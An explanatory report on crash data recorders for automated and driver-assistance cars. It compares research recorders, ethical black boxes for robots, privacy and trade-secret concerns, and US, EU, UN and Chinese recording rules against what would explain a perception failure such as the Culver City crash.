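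*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with a disagreement trigger and an anomaly trigger. The disagreement trigger compared the output of a camera-based neural network with that of a lidar-based one. To limit false alarms, it considered only objects inside a zone that the car calculated from its speed, steering angle and braking distance. A disagreement in that zone could stop the car and save the raw sensor data and both networks' outputs, which is close to what an investigator would need to identify the stage that failed.

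In a car park test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the ID.3's path. The camera network reported a truck, while the lidar network identified no vehicle. Once the box was inside the zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. One network had reported a vehicle that wasn't there, which is the opposite of the Williston problem. Comparing the two networks should also work when one misses a real truck, but this test did not cover that case.

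The anomaly monitor checked camera images for scenes that differed from the training data. When it flagged a person lying on the road, the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception network with that recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

The retraining shows how recordings can help repair a weakness, but it also shows a limit of the trigger. Once the training data include a kind of scene, the monitor treats it as normal, even though the network may still miss an object in it. A truck on a clear afternoon is familiar, so an anomaly monitor might have saved nothing at Williston. Aslam and colleagues describe their tests as qualitative and tested each monitor separately. They intended the recordings for retraining and did not ask anyone to explain a failure from them.

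### Ranking recordings by value

A recorder can also save everything for a while and then delete the least useful parts. The usual continuous buffer deletes the oldest data first. Yao and Atkins instead proposed scoring each frame by how rare the event in it was, compressing ordinary frames heavily, and deleting the lowest-scoring recordings.

In a simulated drive of a little over three hours, with 500 MB of storage, the recorder kept all 541 frames in which another car cut in dangerously close, while a buffer that deleted the oldest data kept 113. But the simulator gave the recorder every car's exact position, and a real recorder would have to detect these events without that information.

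*Smart Black Box 2.0* (Feng, Yao and Atkins, 2021) tested the idea on real dashcam video, with 500 clips of accidents and other anomalies mixed into more than 100 hours of mostly ordinary driving. The recorder used one network to score how abnormal a scene was and another to classify the type of accident. It reduced the ordinary frames to 15% of their original size and the anomalous ones to 19%, so it compressed many of the accidents almost as heavily as the traffic around them. The anomalous frames took up 0.41% as much storage as the ordinary ones before compression and 0.51% afterwards. With correct labels, the figure after compression rose to 6.60%. The storage scheme therefore works well when the important frames are correctly labelled, but the networks were poor at identifying them.

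The weak categories included collisions with obstacles and with vehicles that were stationary, stopping or starting. A recorder would need to do well on these categories to capture the crashes in Culver City and Philadelphia. They are difficult partly because the abnormality score measures how unstable the predicted positions of detected objects are, so an object the detector misses adds nothing to the score. If the recorder used the same detector as the driving system, it would tend to fail at the same moments. A separate detector would help, though the two might still share weaknesses if their training images were similar.

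For crashes, a plain buffer with a long window and several independent triggers seems safer than a recorder that ranks data by importance. Ranking is more useful for deciding which near misses to keep when storage runs short.

### The ethical black box

The best-developed proposals for recording a machine's decisions come from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should have a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's relevant internal status. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) added the high-level decisions made by the robot's AI to the data that should be recorded.

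*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) made the stronger claim that an investigator with a record of internal states could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The claim was about a component that reasons about ethics, and it is plausible if that component uses explicit rules. With a learned detector, an investigator would still have to interpret the internal states.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for time-stamped records, with the oldest overwritten when storage is full. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The records can include sensor readings, motor commands, camera images and each decision with its reason, but all of these are optional, so a robot could meet the draft standard without saving any images. A manufacturer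 could put candidate boxes and scores in a field left for its own use, but the draft doesn't specify them.

The field for reasons would suit a rule-based planner, because the software could store the rule it applied. A detector that missed a truck could record only something like "no object above the threshold", which repeats its output.

The project behind the draft had built and tested recorders for two small robots, e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022). A later test included an investigation of a staged accident. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues had volunteers act out two incidents in a warehouse. In one, a worker wearing a powered exoskeleton might have pushed a colleague. In the other, the exoskeleton lost power while he was lifting boxes because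 the researchers had disconnected it. Two volunteer investigators who did not know the script then interviewed the witnesses and read the log, which held 12 values a second.

They identified the power loss with high confidence, since every value in the log had dropped to zero. They could not determine whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, but an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from recording data from the muscle sensors, which would have shown what the worker was trying to do. The experiment, which included no perception failure, gives good evidence that a simple log can reveal a simple fault and that one missing input can leave a question unanswered.

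Tests of related recorders have similar limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, tested its recorder on simulated failures, using questions the experimenters had written. Feng and colleagues used video of real accidents, but they measured which frames the recorder kept, not whether anyone could explain the accidents from them. None of these projects used its recorder to explain a real crash in which a vision network had missed an obstacle. The record from Uber's test car in Tempe is a better guide to what richer data can do.

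### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Recorders that keep more data face several objections, some of which the public may share. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) warns that ethical risks and legal implications could provoke resistance to recording in automated vehicles.

The objection about cost is strongest for raw frames. Sixteen gigabytes of storage is cheap, but the car also needs spare working memory, fast copying and backup power, all built to survive a crash. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a precedent for continuous recording, a large US trial of connected cars that logged vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, but acknowledges that such logging may not always be practicable. The trial kept its costs down by compressing the video heavily. Yao and Atkins put the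 video at 17 TB for nearly 64,400 hours of driving, which works out at about 0.6 Mbit/s for all four cameras together. Analysts could watch it, but Yao and Atkins considered the quality too poor for automatic scene recognition.

A manufacturer could answer the cost objection by building the recorder in tiers. The 414 MB tier adds little hardware to a car that already has cameras and a powerful computer, and Tesla's cars could already send a collision snapshot with video in 2019. Raw frames could be added later or saved only from the forward camera, which would take 2 GB for 30 seconds. The forward camera's frames would be enough to replay a detector that processes each camera separately, but not a network that combines all eight.

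Privacy is a harder problem because the cameras record pedestrians, number plates and the driver's route. A buffer that overwrites itself limits the harm, since most images disappear within a minute. Triggers for near misses weaken this protection by saving images of people who were never in a crash. A designer has to weigh this loss of privacy against the extra evidence, and could delete near-miss recordings sooner than crash recordings.

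Some methods from research on AI agents would also work in cars. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a default period, which a developer could extend if an investigation needs them. Public reports would contain redacted versions, and investigators would get fuller ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds cryptographic erasure, in which the recorder encrypts the data and destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. This works only if the operator destroys the master key, because anyone who has it can recreate the keys for individual events. Whether such erasure would satisfy European data-protection law depends partly on what the remaining metadata reveal.

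Redaction also conflicts with replay, because blurring a face or a number plate changes the pixels that the network receives. The investigator would need the original frames under restricted access, while the public report could show a blurred copy.

Companies also worry about losing trade secrets. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees who worked with safety data from automated vehicles at 12 organisations. The interviewees regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. They also thought collections of crash data revealed how a company trained and improved its models. Sharing data was politically difficult even inside a company.

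Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating knowledge that should be public from knowledge a company may keep private. Companies could, for example, put dangerous road situations on a shared simulation platform without revealing the models that handle them, or use universities as intermediaries. These proposals are for competitors exchanging large collections of data, but a crash investigator asks for only one recording, which reveals much less.

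The choice of data can reduce the conflict further. Raw frames show a public road and very little about the network, whereas candidate scores and activations show how the network responds. A fingerprint identifies the software without disclosing any weights. The manufacturer could therefore hand over the frames and run the replay on its own premises, while the investigator chooses which conditions to change and checks the fingerprint. This protects the weights, but the manufacturer must still have kept the old software and a computer that can run it.

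The recording also has to be safe from the company whose product is under investigation. The Key Largo car, for example, deleted its own copy of the snapshot after uploading it. A recorder could keep its copy until an investigator releases it and send a fingerprint of the recording to a third party. Anyone could then check whether the recording had changed, but if someone had deleted it, only a second copy would help.

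## What rules and standards require cars to record

Investigators know about the late detection in Philadelphia only because Ford chose to record it. No U.S. federal rule requires a car to store anything about its driver-assistance system. According to the NTSB, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help, and Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier to read one of the modules.

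Some other jurisdictions require more. In the Culver City crash, the Tesla's log first shows a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact, and six explanations fit that entry. One way to compare the rules is to ask whether the data they require would have shown why the detection came so late. Most of the rules are meant only to establish how the car moved and who was driving it, so a rule can fail this test and still be useful.

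Many of the rules depend on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot and BlueCruise are Level 2. From Level 3 up, the system handles the whole driving task while it is on, although at Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over when the system signals.

### The US rule on event data recorders

Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the contents and format of an EDR's data. It applies only to cars and other light vehicles built since September 2012 that have an EDR. Manufacturers don't have to fit one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models could record such data.

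An EDR saves its data when a crash exceeds a specified threshold or deploys a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag. The required data include speed, braking and throttle. In the San Antonio crash, the entries showing that the Ford never requested emergency braking came from fields that Part 563 does not require.

The original rule covered the last five seconds before a crash, with two samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended this to 20 seconds with ten samples a second, so each quantity now needs about 200 readings instead of 10. NHTSA wanted the longer recording to capture what drivers do as they approach and cross a junction, such as rolling through a stop sign. It wanted the faster sampling to catch quick events, such as pressing the wrong pedal, that can fall between samples half a second apart.

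A 20-second recording triggered by the airbags would have been just long enough to cover the whole approach at Williston, but it would have contained only the kind of data already in Tesla's own log.

Part 563 does not require the data needed to explain the Culver City crash. The rule did not apply to the 2014 Tesla because the car had no event data recorder (EDR). An EDR built to the new specification would have stored the car's acceleration towards the fire engine in fine detail, but it would not have been required to record anything about Autopilot, the collision warning or the fire engine.

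Even this extension will take years to reach every new car. NHTSA first set a deadline of September 2027, and manufacturers petitioned against it. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the deadline with a phase-in. Of each manufacturer's new vehicles with EDRs, 25% must comply from September 2028, 50% from 2029, 75% from 2030 and all from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

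### What the NTSB has asked for

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand an automated control system's part in a crash (recommendation H-17-37). The data had to reflect "the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions". The NTSB also asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make sure that at least NTSB and NHTSA investigators could readily obtain the data (H-17-39).

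Neither recommendation lists detected objects, scores or camera images. If both had been in force at the time of the Culver City crash, the record would have shown that Autopilot was on, that it accelerated and that it never braked, all of which Tesla's log showed anyway. The recommendations would have been more useful with a manufacturer that recorded less than Tesla or was slower to hand over its data.

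The government did not act on either recommendation. The NTSB classified the response as unacceptable in 2020, and in March 2026 it closed both as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". Its replacement is H-26-3. In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that every new car capable of Level 2 driving records at least four kinds of data:

- whether the system was available
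- whether it was engaged, or refused to activate
- alerts to the driver
- faults in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane keeping and the automation itself

These data would answer some questions that now depend on the manufacturer's cooperation, such as whether the Philadelphia Ford gave the collision warning that its system requested. At Culver City, the fault entries might also have shown that the system had not detected a blocked or broken camera. But software that scores a fire engine just below the threshold is working normally, so it would record no fault, and the late detection would remain unexplained.

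The NTSB's analysis lists "system hazard detection" among the critical information that is inconsistent or inaccessible without federal rules, but the four items in its recommendation do not include it. NHTSA could add it, since the four items are only a minimum.

NHTSA's autumn 2024 agenda included an early public consultation on adding data about partial automation to Part 563. The agency dropped the plan in 2025, and its 2026 amendment changed only the timetable and progress reporting.

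NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example because someone died or an airbag deployed. The order does not require the car to record anything, so a report can contain only what the manufacturer has. Companies can also have parts of a report redacted before publication.

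The totals reflect how differently manufacturers collect data. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars had transmitted. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect such crashes, and the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many. The NTSB's Recommendation H-26-2 would require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of a reportable crash. These notifications would help NHTSA find crashes like the one at Culver City but not explain them.

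### European and UN rules

The European Union requires event data recorders (EDRs) instead of only regulating those that manufacturers choose to fit. The requirement has applied to new passenger-car models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. The recorder must store the car's motion and the state and activation of its safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB points out that these systems include adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so the record in effect shows whether a Level 2 system was on.

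The NTSB says the EU recorder covers the 30 seconds before a crash. That figure may be too high, since the underlying UN Regulation No. 160 is usually described as covering five seconds. Either period would include the 0.49 seconds at Culver City, but a record that a braking system activated would not show what its camera had detected. The data required by the EU rule therefore couldn't explain a perception failure either, though the rule would have given investigators in San Antonio a required record of the systems' status.

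The UN has separate rules for cars that drive themselves. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records a time-stamped entry when, for example, the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. NHTSA describes the entries in such recorders as "flags" that distinguish between human and machine operation.

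A flag would have helped in some of the disputes over who was driving, but it would have added little at Culver City, where Autopilot was known to be on. If the system never started an emergency manoeuvre, the log would have no entry for one, and the investigator would again have to work out what its absence meant.

Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, so it is the UN rule closest to Autopilot and BlueCruise. It relies mainly on manufacturers for safety data, requiring them to monitor their systems in use and report safety problems. These reports could reveal a pattern of late detections across many cars. But, as under the US order, they depend on what the manufacturer has kept, so they would not by themselves have explained this late detection.

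The UN's newest rules cover automated driving more broadly. UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), from the UN commission hosting the negotiations, shows that governments endorsed guidance on these recorders in June 2025 while still exploring how to include recording in the regulations. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial online guide, identifies the resulting texts as Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It also reports that a UN working party assigned continuing DSSAD work to a new task force in September 2026. Both texts concern automated driving systems, so neither would apply to a Level 2 car like the Culver City Tesla.

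### China's rules on objects and images

China's standard GB 44497-2024 comes closest to requiring a record of perception. According to a translated extract of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), it applies from 1 January 2026 to new models seeking approval. It covers automated driving, meaning Level 3 and above.

The standard allows two types of recorder in passenger cars. A Type I recorder saves data around an event, which can be a collision or a system command to brake harder than 5 m/s². A Type II recorder stores data continuously while the system is on. Buses and larger goods vehicles must have a Type II recorder.

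The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's consultation draft, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, sets out the detailed data requirements, which may differ in the final version. Under the draft, a Type I recorder covers 15 seconds before an event to 5 seconds after it, and a Type II recorder holds at least eight hours. The recorder stores, ten times a second, the type, position and relative speed of each detected object, and must have room for at least nine objects.

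The draft also requires at least four pictures of the road per second. A manufacturer can use one forward view of at least 900,000 pixels, or four views of at least 280,000 pixels each that together cover all 360 degrees around the car. The forward view would have 47 times as many pixels as the images in Ford's module. If it were 1,280 pixels wide and covered 100 degrees, a fire engine 2.5 m wide would be about 45 pixels across at a distance of 40 m, enough for a person to see it.

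If the Culver City Tesla had carried such a recorder, it would have stored roughly 25 to 35 lists of objects and 10 to 14 pictures between the time the vehicle in front departed and the warning. With these, investigators could have told some of the six explanations apart.

| Explanation | What the Chinese draft's data would show |
|---|---|
| Detection not logged | The fire engine is on the object list before the warning |
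| Object placed outside the path | The fire engine is on the list, but in the wrong place |
| No candidate object | No fire engine on the list |
| Score under the threshold | The same |
| Radar return filtered out | The same |
| Camera and radar disagreeing | Probably the same, unless the list includes unconfirmed objects |

The draft partly passes the test because the data it requires would show whether the system had detected the fire engine and then misjudged or ignored it. If the system had not detected it, the images would show the investigator what the software missed, but not the stage at which it was lost. They would help to identify what in the scene had caused the miss, but four compressed images a second are too few to replay a network that uses the preceding video.

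The recorder keeps only the most probable type for each object, so the scores that might explain a changing label, like the one in Tempe, would be missing. In the heavy traffic at Culver City, other cars might have filled all nine places, and the draft does not specify which objects to keep when there are more than nine.

The draft lets each manufacturer define the range of object data to match what its system can perceive. An end-to-end network without an object list could therefore have little object data to store, which would leave the pictures as the main evidence.

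The draft addresses two problems from the US investigations. It requires the recorder to save data up to the moment of impact even if the crash cuts off its normal power, which could have preserved the missing record in San Antonio. It also requires manufacturers either to offer outsiders an independent way to extract the data, with public instructions, or to use a standard connector and procedure.

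Other provisions would have helped less in Key Largo, where Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision. The Type I requirement applies while the automated system is active, and the recording can end when the system switches off. Read literally, the requirement might not cover a collision just after the system disengages, although the recorder would still log the time of disengagement. The US reporting order avoids this problem by counting any system in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

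The draft also lets the car erase protected crash records when its storage is full, if the manufacturer has stored them safely on its own server. Investigators would then depend on the manufacturer to produce its copy, which Tesla failed to do in Key Largo.

China has extended mandatory recording to driver assistance. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that standard GB 47955-2026 includes data recording and covers three kinds of Level 2 system, from single-lane assistance to systems that follow a navigation route. Li (2026), in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*, says the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. About 70% of new passenger cars in China have such a system.

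*Intelligent and connected vehicle — Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system* (2025), a September draft from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, would prevent a navigation-assisted system from switching on unless the recorder is ready to record. No US rule makes recording a condition of using driver assistance.

The data elements are in an annex to the draft. The draft's definitions closely follow those for automated driving, including the same two types of recorder and the same term for a camera's field of view. This suggests that Level 2 recorders may also have to store images. If the annex requires the same object data as the GB 44497 draft, the standard would pass the same half of the test and, unlike that draft, would cover a car like the Culver City Tesla.

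Courts can also help investigators and victims get the data. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, September 2026 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court lets courts order manufacturers and other data holders to produce "true and complete" event records when these are needed to determine a crash's cause. The guidance covers both driver assistance and automated driving.

### Voluntary standards

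Engineers have also written voluntary recording standards for manufacturers. According to its abstract, standard 1616.1 from the IEEE (2023), a professional body for electrical engineers, defines data elements for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5. It also compiles the elements used in event recorders and automated-driving recorders for partly and fully automated cars, and includes a way to lock the car's diagnostic port against tampering. SAE J3197 is a recommended practice for data loggers in automated driving systems.

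Both are useful mainly because they give different manufacturers' data common definitions, so an investigator could compare crashes without first learning each company's format. But they mainly cover automation at Level 3 and above, and neither binds a manufacturer unless a regulator or a contract adopts it. A company could follow both in its automated cars and record much less in its Level 2 cars.

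### How the requirements compare

The table includes Ford's module as an example of what a manufacturer chose to record. The row for GB 44497 is based on the data requirements in the consultation draft.

| Rule or recorder | Who was in control | What the car did | What it detected | What it nearly detected | What its cameras saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, as amended | No | Yes | No | No | No |
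| Part 563 with H-26-3 added | Yes | Yes, with alerts | No | No | No |
| EU event recorder | In effect | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes | Selected events | No | No | No |
| China's GB 44497 | Yes | Yes | Room for at least nine objects | No | Four images a second |
| Ford BlueCruise module (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Vehicle ahead only | Only that vehicle's confidence level | Six small images |

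None of the requirements in the table covers rejected candidates or their scores, so the column for near detections is almost empty. Ford's confidence level comes closest, but it applies only after the system has selected a vehicle ahead.

### Arguments about going further

The dispute over Part 563 suggests how manufacturers might respond to a broader requirement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, told NHTSA that the agency had probably overestimated the safety benefits of the 20-second rule and that less burdensome requirements could achieve similar results. The Vehicle Suppliers Association argued that the extra data would take longer to save after a crash. Recorders might then need larger capacitors for backup power, new circuit boards and housings, and possibly new crash tests.

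NHTSA estimates the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 a vehicle, depending on whether the recorder needs new hardware. Ten quantities of two bytes each, with 200 samples of each, take up only 4 kB, so the suppliers' concern is more plausibly about redesigning a part that has to work during a crash than about memory. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay and said that the change needed only minimal software work and a little extra memory.

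The object lists in the Chinese draft are also small. Recording six values for each of nine objects, ten times a second for 20 seconds, produces 10,800 values, or about 22 kB at two bytes a value. The 80 pictures would take much more space, perhaps 16 MB at 200 kB each, but still far less than the raw frames needed for an accurate replay. Storage cost is therefore a weak argument against requiring a basic list of detected objects, though designing and testing the recorder would cost more than the memory.

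Part 563 applies only to cars with an EDR, so manufacturers can avoid its requirements by disabling the recorder. The Alliance warned that some might do this if they could not redesign their recorders in time. NHTSA gave this risk as one reason for the delay, since investigators would then have no EDR data from those cars. The EU removes that option by making the recorder compulsory.

NHTSA could not estimate how many lives better crash data would save, because the data help only indirectly, through later rules and improved designs. It would have the same difficulty with perception data, although those data could point engineers to a specific repair.

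A rule requiring cars to record images would raise harder privacy issues than the 20-second rule did. NHTSA answered privacy concerns about EDRs partly by pointing out that Part 563 does not require data that identify a person. It could not give that answer for pictures of the road. US law makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee and limits access by others, but this does not protect pedestrians who appear in the images.

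A group within the IEEE urged NHTSA to keep the 2027 deadline and adopt standard 1616.1, arguing that the memory needed was "relatively small". NHTSA declined because the request went beyond its proposal and would need a separate rulemaking. It regards EDRs and DSSADs as "distinct systems with separate regulatory trajectories", and says it would have to begin a process to consider US rules if the United States voted for a global regulation on DSSADs.

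That division leaves Level 2 cars with no required record of their automation. Part 563 applies to them but does not require data on the automation, and DSSAD rules cover automation only from Level 3 upwards. The NTSB calls the US government's inaction "alarming", given what other jurisdictions already require, and its recommendation H-26-3 would add basic Level 2 data to Part 563. Even if NHTSA accepted it in full, an investigator of another crash like the one in Culver City would still need the manufacturer's voluntary records to find out what the camera had detected.
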